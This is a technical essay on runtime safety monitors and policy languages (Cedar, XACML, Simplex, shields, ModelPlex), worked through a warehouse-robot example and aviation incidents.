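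Each ruleset needs its own coverage check. A solver can do this check if the rules' conditions belong to a logic it can decide, which is one reason to keep a policy language small. Unbounded counters, for example, can make such questions undecidable. Cutler and colleagues built a tool that translates Cedar rules into formulas and uses a solver to check whether two rulesets allow the same requests. In their examples, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. One could check coverage with the same tool by changing every forbid into a permit and comparing the result with a single rule that permits everything. If the two differ, the solver returns a request that none of the rules covers.

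No one can prove that a language is expressive enough, because there is no formal list of all the rules people will need. But one can prove that it expresses a defined class of rules, and list what it leaves out. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar has no floating-point numbers or regular expressions. Its decimals stop at four places. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a rule could multiply only by a constant, so it could not have calculated the robot's braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. Cedar rules also keep no record of earlier commands. For the gripper rule, the surrounding program would have to record whether the gripper is down and include this in each request. Calculating the braking distance or tracking the gripper outside Cedar moves part of the check from the verified language into the trusted base.

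These omissions make the analyses possible. Rego, a language used in the Open Policy Agent project, can express more complicated rules, but evaluating them takes exponential time in the worst case. Rego is based on Datalog, a logic language for which no program can decide in general whether two rulesets are equivalent.

### The checks of 1996

The standard checks for conflicts and gaps come from requirements for aircraft software. Constance Heitmeyer, Ralph Jeffords and Bruce Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), worked with requirements written as tables. Each entry pairs a condition with the value that some output must take when the condition holds. For conditions c₁ to cₙ, their tool checks two properties:

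- Disjointness: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is false for every two different conditions, so no situation selects two values.
- Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is true, so every situation selects at least one.

When they applied the tool to the requirements for the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft, it found violations of both properties.

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published similar checks the same year in *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements*. They tried the checks on TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS II has too many states to list, so their method checks small parts of the specification and uses composition rules to extend the results to the whole.

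The warehouse robot is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an engineer notices that a loaded robot rolls backwards on slopes when it drives too slowly, and adds a third rule: on a ramp, v is at least 0.4 m/s. The nearest person may be near (less than 2 m away), far or at an unknown distance, and the robot may be on a ramp or on flat ground. That makes six cases:

| Person | Ground | Rules that apply | Speeds that obey them (m/s) | Result |
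|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | flat | 1 | at most 0.25 | decided |
| near | ramp | 1 and 3 | none | conflict |
| far | flat | 2 | at most 1.5 | decided |
| far | ramp | 2 and 3 | 0.4 to 1.5 | decided |
| unknown | flat | none | no limit given | gap |
| unknown | ramp | 3 | at least 0.4 | gap: no upper limit |

In the conflict, the robot must drive at 0.25 m/s or less and also at 0.4 m/s or more. Stopping doesn't help, because 0 is below 0.4. A programmer could resolve the conflict by giving rule 1 priority, but that protects the person only if the brakes hold a loaded robot on the slope. The check can find the conflict, but someone who knows the robot has to decide how to resolve it.

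Both gaps come from the distance sensor. Rule 2 begins with "otherwise", which is defined in the robot's specification as "when the nearest person is at least 2 m away". If "otherwise" also included an unknown distance, the gaps would disappear from the table, but the robot could drive at 1.5 m/s with a broken sensor. A rule set with a catch-all rule always passes the coverage check, even if that rule is unsafe in some cases, so passing may only mean that somebody wrote one.

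Default deny closes the gap on flat ground because no rule permits any speed there. On the ramp, the result depends on how the programmer has written rule 3. If the code treats the rule as a permission, "allow v when on a ramp and v ≥ 0.4", a command for 3 m/s passes. Rule 3 must instead restrict the speeds that other rules permit.

The original disjointness check needs a small change for rulesets like this one. It would also report the far-and-ramp case, because two conditions are true there, even though any speed from 0.4 to 1.5 obeys both rules. When rules set limits instead of selecting values, an overlap is a conflict only if no command satisfies all the limits. A tool must also handle some arithmetic, because if it treats "nearer than 2 m" and "at least 2 m away" as unrelated statements, it will report overlaps that can't occur.

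### Fixing the verdict in advance: XACML and Cedar

A policy language can also settle overlaps and gaps by a general convention. XACML, an access-control standard that the industry body OASIS first published in 2003, offers authors a choice of conventions. Evaluating a rule gives one of four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule doesn't concern this request) or Indeterminate (something went wrong). The author then picks a combining algorithm, which merges the results of several rules into one. Four algorithms from version 3.0 give these results, next to Cedar's single convention:

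| Convention | One rule permits, another forbids | No rule applies | One rule permits, a forbidding rule has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides | Deny | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
| XACML permit-overrides | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit |
| XACML deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| XACML permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Cedar | Deny | Deny | Allow |

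Another XACML algorithm, first-applicable, makes the result depend on the order of the rules. The program that asked for the decision must then handle NotApplicable and Indeterminate. The standard describes programs that treat everything except Permit as a refusal, and others that treat everything except Deny as permission. XACML is total in the sense that it always returns some result, but the rules alone don't determine whether a command will run. A proof must also cover the combining algorithm and the program that asked for the decision. Cutler and colleagues found that earlier analysis tools handled only parts of XACML, and that one of them was neither sound nor complete even for the part it handled.

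Cedar has only the one convention, and its developers proved in Lean that their model of Cedar follows it. Disselkoen and colleagues list seven properties. Four concern the decision: a forbid rule that applies always overrides permits, a request that no rule permits is denied, every allowed request has a permit rule behind it, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. To save time, Cedar may set aside rules that mention other people or objects before it evaluates a request, and the proof of the fifth property shows that this never changes the verdict. The last two are termination and the soundness of the validator, a tool that checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them.

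Giving forbid rules priority doesn't remove conflicts. In Cedar, the robot's rules 1 and 3 would become two forbid rules, one against speeds above 0.25 near people and one against speeds below 0.4 on ramps. With a person near the ramp, Cedar would correctly deny every speed, whatever the order of the rules, and raise no error. The engineer would learn about the conflict from the six-case check or when the robot stopped on a slope.

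### What proof and testing each found

The proofs cover a model of Cedar, not the program that customers run. The model is about 1,700 lines of Lean, with 5,700 lines of proofs, while the production code is about 15,700 lines of Rust. The developers use differential testing to check that the two behave the same way. They generate millions of random rules and requests, run both versions on each, and investigate every difference. The tests run every day, for six hours on each part.

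Disselkoen and colleagues report that work on the model and its proofs uncovered 4 bugs, all in the validator, and that testing uncovered 21. Differential tests found 10 of the 21, the round-trip tests found 8, and random tests of the validator's soundness found 3. Some of the 10 differences were mistakes in the Lean model. For example, it rejected "::", a legitimate way to abbreviate an internet address. The proofs could not have exposed that mistake, because none of the seven properties defines a correct address.

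Testing missed at least nine bugs. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which the random generator was extremely unlikely to produce. The developers found it only when they tried and failed to prove that the validator always terminates. In another, the production code mishandled Cedar's "in" operator, which many rules use to check whether a user belongs to a group, and no generated input exposed the error. Some inputs also exercised very little code, because in a typical run of one generator more than a third of the conditions were just "true" or "false".

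Cedar, the best-known verified policy language, has proofs of order independence and termination, but its parser, which has to get the structure of every rule right, has no Lean model. The developers say it is unclear what they could prove about one, and they rely on testing instead. Proving the running code correct is a separate and larger job.

### A rule that raises an error

In the last column of the table above, Cedar allows a request although a forbid rule was meant to stop it. The robot shows how this happens. In Cedar, with speeds in millimetres per second and distances in millimetres, its first two rules might look like this:

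```
permit (principal, action == Action::"setSpeed", resource)
when { context.speed >= 0 && context.speed <= 1500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"setSpeed", resource)
when { context.distance < 2000 && context.speed > 250 };
```

The context holds the facts that the surrounding program supplies with each request. If the distance sensor fails and the program leaves the distance out, Cedar can't compare the missing number with 2000, so the forbid rule raises an error. Cedar then ignores that rule and applies the permit rule, which allows the robot to drive at 1.5 m/s with a failed sensor.

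The same thing can happen in ordinary software. One Cloud Please gives a ruleset that permits connections to all servers but forbids connections to the administrators' server unless a field called viaAdminNetwork is true. The rule's author expected the field to be false for outside connections, but the program that calls Cedar omits it. The forbid rule then fails with an error, and outsiders can connect to that server.

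All of this is consistent with the Lean proofs. Evaluation ended and gave a verdict, so Cedar is still total. The theorem about forbid rules covers only rules that evaluate to true, and this rule evaluated to an error.

According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered denying every request that triggers an error. They decided against it because an application with 100 working rules might then suddenly refuse everybody because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar reports each error along with its verdict, so an application can still refuse the request. The production code of Cedar 4.11.0 has a setting for error handling, but its only option so far is to skip the rule.

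For a website with many customers, this reasoning is understandable. It is much weaker for a monitor, where a wrong refusal usually costs less than a wrong permission. The two kinds of rule also differ. Skipping a faulty permit can only make Cedar stricter, but skipping a faulty forbid removes a protection. A monitor built on Cedar should therefore refuse any command whose evaluation reports an error, and its authors should write forbid rules that also apply when information is missing:

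```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"setSpeed", resource)
unless { context has distance &&
         (context.distance >= 2000 || context.speed <= 250) };
```

Now a missing distance makes the condition false, and the rule forbids the command.

The validator can find such mistakes early. The rule's author supplies a schema, which describes the fields in a request and marks those that may be missing, and the validator rejects any rule that uses an optional field without first checking that it is there. It also catches misspelled names. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a rule with "Uzer" instead of "User", which is well-formed but never matches anything. Someone will soon complain if the mistake is in a permit rule, but a mistake in a forbid rule removes the protection and may go unnoticed until somebody does the forbidden thing.

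The proof shows that rules which pass the validator never cause a type error, provided that requests match the schema. A few other errors remain possible, such as a sum too large for 64 bits. A newer query can show that a particular rule never raises any error, according to a slide deck titled *Lean*, but it relies on a solver that has not itself been proved correct. The translation into the solver's language can also introduce errors. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that such errors can silently invalidate the results and are hard to catch by testing alone, and presents a framework for proving such analyses correct.

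### One policy in three languages

Implementing a policy several times and comparing the verdicts can reveal errors in any one implementation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) does this for four principles of the GDPR, the European data-protection law. An agent must have consent before it uses personal data for purposes that require consent, may use data only for declared purposes, may use only the data that a purpose requires, and may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be erased.

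They wrote the policy in Python for the monitor that runs alongside the agent, in Rego for outside auditors, and in a temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to earlier and later events. The erasure rule is naturally a statement about the future, that no event after an erasure mentions the person. For monitoring, they turned it into a condition on the past, which is true when the current event mentions the person and an erasure happened earlier.

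The Python and temporal-logic versions gave the same verdicts on all 400 recorded runs that Kahani and colleagues compared, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720 runs used to compare them. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the translations are faithful on runs of this kind. Cedar's developers tested far more inputs, in the millions, and still missed an error in a basic operator.

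Agreement among the three versions also can't show that the policy interprets the law correctly, since all three express the same interpretation. Suppose a tool call serves both customer support, which needs an email address and an order number, and marketing, which needs only the email address. The rule that Kahani and colleagues wrote lets the call carry the order number because one of its purposes requires it. A stricter lawyer might object that marketing then has data it doesn't need. The three versions could have agreed just as perfectly on a rule forbidding this.

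Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the GDPR is not the only reasonable one. As a further check, they gave a language model the text of the law and asked it to label 251 violations that their test procedure had identified. It agreed on 88% overall, but only 71% of those that concerned consent. They attribute the difference to real uncertainty about when a new use of data requires consent.

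The three versions also shared the same input. Before any rule applies, another program must recognise what kinds of personal data a message contains. When Kahani and colleagues made the monitor overlook each kind with a probability of 10%, up to 12% of the violations in a test category got through. At a probability of 50%, up to 60% did. They conclude that this recognition step is the system's main weakness.

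### How much a designer needs to prove

Several of these proofs become trivial if the language is designed well. A quick mechanical check is enough to show that an LL(1) grammar is unambiguous, and a language without loops or recursion needs only a short argument for termination. If permit and forbid have a fixed precedence, rule writers don't have to show that no two rules overlap, and default deny keeps commands they didn't foresee from running. Cedar's figures fit this pattern, with 347 lines of proof for its evaluator and authoriser against 4,686 for the validator, which has to account for every rule that could be written.

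So a monitor with a few simple prohibitions shouldn't need a proof of coverage before it is used. Default deny is enough, provided that restrictions can't act as permissions and that errors lead to refusal. The case for the 1996 checks is much stronger where refusal is itself dangerous. A collision-avoidance system that gives no advice leaves two aircraft on course for each other, and a robot that stops on a ramp may roll back. In such systems the default can itself do harm, so somebody has to examine each case in which the monitor would use it.

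No choice of grammar or default can show that the rules match what their authors intended. Cedar's developers accept responsibility for evaluating rules correctly and leave it to users to write the right ones, though tools can help. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, an author rewrites a rule to stop interns from creating task lists, and the solver finds an intern who can no longer view his own lists. The author can recognise the mistake at once because the solver shows a concrete request by a particular person. But the solver found it by comparing the new rules with the old ones, so if the old rules had contained the same mistake, it would have reported no change.

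## From 1998: monitors for moving machines, and what happens after a refusal

A refused payment leaves the money where it is, but a robot is already moving when its monitor refuses a speed command, and the motor still needs an instruction. A monitor for a moving machine therefore needs a fallback for every refusal, and the fallback must be safe to carry out from the machine's current state. For example, braking will stop a robot in time if it is ten metres from a wall, but not if it is ten centimetres away and moving at full speed.

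A monitor for a physical machine has to enforce a stricter rule than the one it protects, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. In ordinary software, a monitor can often check the critical rule directly and suspend the program when the rule fails. A physical machine cannot go back and try something else. If a car must stay at least one foot from other cars, a monitor that waits until the distance is one foot may act too late to prevent a collision. It has to enforce a minimum distance that grows with speed.

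*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment. The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

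### How fast the robot may approach a wall

Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a stationary wall d metres away. Its brakes take b metres per second off its speed every second, and the monitor checks a command every ε seconds. If the monitor allows a speed v, the robot may hold that speed until the next check and travel vε. If it brakes then, it needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2b). The command is safe if there is room for both distances:

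vε + v²/(2b) ≤ d

Take d = 1.2 m, b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. The robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and the controller asks to continue at that speed. Holding it for 0.1 s would take 0.15 m and braking 1.125 m, which makes 1.275 m, so the monitor refuses and brakes at once. The robot stops 7.5 cm short of the wall. One more step at 1.5 m/s would have left it 1.05 m from the wall and still in need of 1.125 m. Solving the inequality for v gives the highest speed that the monitor can allow:

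v ≤ −bε + √(b²ε² + 2bd)

Here the limit is about 1.45 m/s. Without the tenth-of-a-second delay between checks, it would be 1.55 m/s.

A short proof shows that this check keeps the robot off the wall if the motor reaches each new speed at once and the brakes work as stated. Let s = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left over if the robot braked now. While the robot brakes, d shrinks by v metres per second and v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate, so s stays constant. While the robot holds a speed v that the monitor has allowed, s shrinks by at most vε, and the monitor allows v only if s is at least vε to begin with. So s never becomes negative. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d can't fall below zero.

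The condition s ≥ 0 is an invariant. It is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the rule that people care about. Finding an invariant is often the hard part of such a proof. "The robot has not hit the wall" is not an invariant by itself, because a single step can take the robot from a state where this is true to one where a collision is certain.

### The Simplex architecture

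Emergency braking needs only one command, but many machines need a whole backup controller. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the best-known design, in which a proven controller takes over if a new one misbehaves. Its purpose was to let engineers upgrade a control system while it was running, and the paper demonstrated the method on a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

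A Simplex system consists of an untrusted controller, which may be complex or learned, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a switch. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) define the recoverable region as the set of states from which the backup controller can satisfy the safety rule. The untrusted controller can issue any command while the machine stays inside this region. When the machine is about to leave the region, the switch hands control to the backup. For the warehouse robot the backup is the brake, and the recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance with v²/(2b) ≤ d.

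Lui Sha, one of the designers of Simplex, developed the idea further in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting example. Engineers have verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, but they can't verify a faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, they use Bubble Sort instead.

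A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's monitor checks only whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, even though they may be incorrect. This works with any source of commands, including people. One of Sha's examples is a pump that gives a surgical patient more morphine at the press of a button and has to remain safe however often the patient presses it.

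The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the aircraft should fly within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller is active.

For this to work, engineers have to verify the backup's control laws. According to Sha's list, they also have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the backup or the switch, and that the backup always runs on time.

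### Fallbacks for machines that cannot stop

A ground vehicle can brake to a stop and a helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that lead to a repeating path, such as a circle in clear air for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. They call the states on such paths a backup set. Once the machine is in this set, the backup controller can keep it there indefinitely.

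The monitor can then simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state that the proposed command would lead to, instead of using a formula for the whole recoverable region. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set, the monitor can allow the command. This is often practical for machines whose recoverable region is too complicated to calculate in advance. But the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and it usually checks only a finite number of points along the path, so it can miss a violation between two points. Hobbs and colleagues consider this good enough for most practical purposes and mention finer steps or added safety margins as remedies.

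An abrupt fallback can also cause trouble. If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set, the controller may immediately send another bad command, and the machine jerks as control switches back and forth. This can wear out the actuators and upset passengers. Some monitors therefore keep the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition. Others replace a bad command with the closest safe one. For the robot, such a monitor would change 1.5 m/s to 1.45. If the controller kept commanding 1.5, the limit would fall to 0.90 m/s at half a metre from the wall and to 0.36 m/s at ten centimetres, so the robot would slow down gradually instead of braking suddenly.

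### When the recoverable region is too small

A proof that the backup works usually has to overestimate where the machine might go. The region where the backup is proven to work is then smaller than the region where it actually works, so the switch activates the backup unnecessarily. This is safe but slows the machine down, and the loss can be large. For a pendulum that a motor balances upright, *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* combined calculations made in advance with calculations made during operation, which made the usable region 227% larger than with the earlier approach.

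Maderbacher and colleagues extend the region during operation, and only where the untrusted controller's commands would lead. When a command would leave the region, the backup takes over as usual. Their program then examines the state that the command would have led to. If it can prove that the backup is safe from there, it adds that state and every state the backup would reach from it to the region. If it can't, it tries to find a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. The next time the controller sends a similar command, the switch may not have to intervene. They tested this on an autonomous racing car and smaller examples.

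Their system also enforces some deadline rules of the form "whenever this happens, that must happen within t seconds". The rule that the brake must come on within half a second has this form, and a monitor that can only allow or halt cannot enforce it. A Simplex system can, because its backup controller acts without waiting for the untrusted one. The proof must show that the backup meets the deadline from every state in the recoverable region.

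### Shields: the check as a game

The recoverable region depends on the backup, since a better backup could rescue the machine from more states. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues took a different approach, called shields, which treats safety as a game between the system and its surroundings. The surroundings can make any move the model permits, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. A state is in the winning region if the system can keep the rule forever from there, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows a command only if it leads to another state in that region.

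A program can calculate the winning region of a finite game by elimination:

1. Begin with all states that don't break the rule.
2. Remove every state in which the surroundings have a move that forces the system out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

Suppose the warehouse robot and a person face each other in an aisle divided into cells. In each turn the person may walk one cell towards the robot. A moving robot advances one cell per turn, even in the turn in which it brakes. A standing robot that starts will begin to advance in the following turn. The rule is that a moving robot must never hit a person. (If the person walks up to a standing robot, nobody has broken the rule.)

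With one empty cell between them, a moving robot has already lost, because both may enter that cell in the same turn. With two empty cells it can brake and come to a stop right in front of the person. If it continued, it could still be moving with no empty cell left. The elimination removes the moving states with zero or one empty cell and then stops. The shield's complete set of permissions fits in a small table:

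| Empty cells | Moving robot may | Standing robot may |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | (already lost) | stay |
| 2 | brake | stay |
| 3 | brake | stay or start |
| 4 or more | brake or continue | stay or start |

The designer doesn't have to invent a fallback, since the calculation finds the safe commands for every state. The shield can also be much simpler than the controller. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues point out in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) that shield synthesis considers only a few critical safety rules, not the system's whole specification, which makes the calculation much easier. The calculation can still become too large, because every added variable multiplies the number of states.

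In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Some of those errors could destroy a real robot. A shield can come before the learner and offer it only the safe commands, or come after it and replace unsafe ones. Either way, the learner can explore without breaking the rule as long as the model of its surroundings is right, which is a demanding condition. If the person in the aisle can cover two cells in a turn, the table is wrong, and the robot may hit someone even when it follows the table exactly.

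### ModelPlex: deriving the check from a proof

Cells and turns describe a rolling robot only roughly. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, starts from a model with the equations of motion and produces a runtime check with a proof.

The model is a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. For the robot, one round of the program α has two parts. First the controller either picks a speed v with vε + v²/(2b) ≤ d or brakes. Then up to ε seconds pass, during which d and v change according to the laws of motion. Engineers prove a statement of this form in advance:

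A → [α*] S

A describes the states in which the robot may start, and S is the safety rule, here d ≥ 0. The star means that α may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof uses an invariant, as the argument about s did. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that engineers have used the theorem prover KeYmaera X for such proofs about ground robots, railways and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

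The proof is about the model, and the real robot may behave differently. The monitor therefore compares the state before a step with the state after it and checks whether the model could have produced the change. Write x for the old values and x⁺ for the new ones. The condition is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), which means that at least one run of α leads from the old values to the new ones. This still contains differential equations, which a small computer can't solve reliably in a tenth of a second. ModelPlex turns it into ordinary arithmetic beforehand, and it proves each step of that transformation. For a robot that holds speed v for t seconds, the result is roughly this:

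0 ≤ t ≤ ε and vε + v²/(2b) ≤ d and d⁺ = d − vt

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the approach to a safety model for self-driving cars and describes the last stage as finishing the proof at runtime. The monitor puts the measured numbers into the formula. If the formula is true, the model can reach the new state, so the safety proof covers it.

Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from the wall and drives towards it at 1.45 m/s for 0.1 s. The model predicts a distance of 1.055 m. If the laser measures 1.00 m, the formula is false even though the command obeyed the rule. The "wall" may be the back of a reversing lorry, or the wheels may have turned faster than the motor driver reported.

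ModelPlex can produce three monitors from one model, of which the first two correspond to the controller and plant monitors in *VeriPhy*:

- The controller monitor uses only the inequality with the braking distance.
- The model monitor uses the whole formula, so it would notice the reversing lorry.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the machine deviated from the model by a limited amount before the next check. If the robot's wheels may turn 5% faster than commanded, the speed limit falls from 1.45 to 1.38 m/s.

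Mitsch and Platzer also prove what a fallback can achieve after each kind of alarm. If the controller monitor rejects a command, that command has not yet had any physical effect. The system can discard it, and the invariant still holds afterwards as long as the fallback's command satisfies the controller monitor. A failed model check is more serious because the monitor detects it from physical effects. Their theorem guarantees recovery if the fallback intervenes at the start of the deviation, but by the time of the alarm the deviation has already lasted up to one step. A prediction monitor helps by keeping some distance in reserve.

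The monitor must also allow for sensor error. No reading from a real laser is exact, so the equation d⁺ = d − vt would fail at almost every step. The 2018 paper is mainly about how to derive monitors that tolerate a known range of sensor error and a known difference between what the controller commands and what the actuator does. If each distance reading may be off by 1 cm, the robot's monitor can accept a disagreement of up to 2 cm. The reading of 1.00 m is off by 5.5 cm, so it would still set off the alarm.

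### An enforcer for cruise control

Sarwar and colleagues write the rule itself as a hybrid automaton. It resembles the security automaton for the gripper, but each state also has equations for how distance and speed change in that state. The monitor can therefore predict a violation that would occur between two checks and insert a command in time to prevent it. They chose adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, whereas Bombarda and colleagues had chosen highway driving in 2025.

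In their simulation a car drives at 10 m/s, 95 m behind another car that holds a constant 50 km/h. The distance must stay above 10 m, and the rule's states allow acceleration only beyond 100 m. A faulty controller sends commands once a second, and the enforcer corrects them:

| Time | Controller sends | Distance | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | accelerate | 98.9 m | holds the command back |
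| 1.29 s | nothing | 100.0 m | releases it |
| 5.22 s | nothing | 100.0 m | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | accelerate | 79.2 m | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | nothing | 70.0 m | inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds the cars are 55.6 m apart. Without the enforcer, the same commands eventually bring the distance below 10 m.

Delaying a physical command is usually risky, but the delay at 1.00 s is acceptable. The enforcer checks the distance again before it releases the command, and a car that accelerates 0.29 s late is no closer to the car in front. This reasoning would not apply to a delayed braking command.

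A rule of this kind is enforceable only if every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. The winning region of a shield meets the same condition. Sarwar and colleagues' method also works only for hybrid automata whose reachable states a program can calculate, which excludes many realistic models. They have not yet tried the enforcer on physical hardware, and one simulated drive behind a car that never brakes is weak evidence of how it would perform in traffic.

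### False readings

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air-data units began sending false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers have a protection that pushes the nose down. The protection acted on the false values and pitched the aircraft down twice within three minutes. More than 100 people were injured, many of them by hitting the ceiling.

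The computers did compare their sensors' readings. When one value suddenly differed from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Australian investigators found that this worked against a single false spike but could fail when a second spike followed 1.2 seconds after the first, a pattern the designers had not planned for.

A proof of the protection's logic would not have helped against false values, just as it would not have helped with the warehouse robot's distance sensor. The accident also shows that a fallback can create danger where there was none, since the pilots were flying level when the protection intervened. A warehouse robot that brakes because of a false reading usually loses only a few seconds, but an aircraft that dives, or a car that brakes hard on a motorway, can injure people. Designers of such machines have to limit wrong interventions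 as carefully as missed ones.

A monitor can allow for sensor error if the error has a known limit. If the robot's distance reading may be up to 5 cm too high, the monitor can subtract 5 cm from every reading, which lowers the speed limit at a reading of 1.2 m from 1.45 to 1.42 m/s. If the error has no limit, no margin is enough, and the robot needs other sensors that fail independently or a check that successive readings are physically possible.

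### A wrong model of the world

The stopping rule assumes that the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. On a wet floor, they might slow it by only 0.8 m/s. A robot that the monitor has allowed to drive at 1.45 m/s would then hit the wall at about 0.64 m/s, even though every check passed. The rule also assumes that the wall stands still. If what the monitor treats as a wall is a forklift reversing toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot needs about 0.78 m more room than the monitor calculated.

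Damage can make a correct model wrong while the machine is running. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, note that a physical failure may change how the system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. The backup controller is then at risk of failing along with the untrusted one, because engineers proved it safe for an undamaged machine. Their RSimplex architecture is meant to handle software and physical failures that happen together.

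A designer can assume weaker brakes and faster forklifts from the start, but the robot then has to drive more slowly all the time. With b = 0.8, the speed limit at 1.2 m falls to about 1.31 m/s, or about 0.90 m/s if the model also includes the forklift. If the model allows for every conceivable event, the only safe speed may be zero. A model monitor lets the designer assume ordinary conditions instead, and raises an alarm when they no longer hold. But the alarm comes after the deviation has begun, so the designer still has to leave enough room for whatever the robot does next.

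Platzer describes combining both ideas for machines that learn. While the world behaves as the model predicts, a verified check confines the learner to safe commands. When the world deviates from the model, the system tries to steer back towards conditions that the model covers.

### Late verdicts

A correct verdict can also arrive too late. If the monitor takes 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s to start braking a robot driving at 1.45 m/s, the robot hits the wall at about 0.76 m/s.

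de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, met this problem with a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person flew it with a game controller, which they considered as unpredictable as a learned program, while six cameras tracked its position. Their monitor, which they call an enforcer, intervenes when the distance to the fence is no more than δP + δB. The first term is the farthest that the drone can fly before the next check, and the second is the farthest that its inertia can carry it after the correction. In the robot's stopping rule, vε and v²/(2b) have the same roles.

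They wrote the enforcer's conditions as logical formulas and used a solver called Z3 to evaluate them during the flight. Storing earlier results made Z3 faster, but they still had no guaranteed limit on how long it would take. So they added a temporal enforcer, a small piece of verified code that runs just before the deadline and commands the drone to hover if Z3 has not finished. In their experiments, it kept the drone inside the fenced area when Z3 took too long.

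The temporal enforcer needs guaranteed computing time. If the main program may use up to C milliseconds in each period and the temporal enforcer up to E, the operating system reserves C + E and interrupts the main program after C. It also has to stop other programs from using up the processor. A classic test by Liu and Layland adds up each program's longest running time divided by its period. If the sum is less than about 0.69 and programs with shorter periods have priority, every program finishes before its next turn. A monitor that needs 10 ms in every 100 ms adds 0.1 to the sum.

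The overdue command may still arrive after the drone has begun to hover, and it is based on an old position. De Niza and colleagues let each system's designer decide what to do with such commands. Discarding them is usually safer, since the controller can calculate a new one from a current reading.

The cruise-control enforcer responded in 4.67 ms on average, and Sarwar and colleagues conclude that it can keep up with fast systems. But a monitor with a deadline has to meet it even in the worst case, which an average can't establish. Z3 was also fast most of the time. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing design methods for setting no real-time deadline by which the backup controller must have corrected a dangerous course.

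### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. At the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

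The Air Force had begun to install the system less than two years earlier. It predicts the path of an automatic pull-up and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over only when waiting any longer would make the recovery too late. By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

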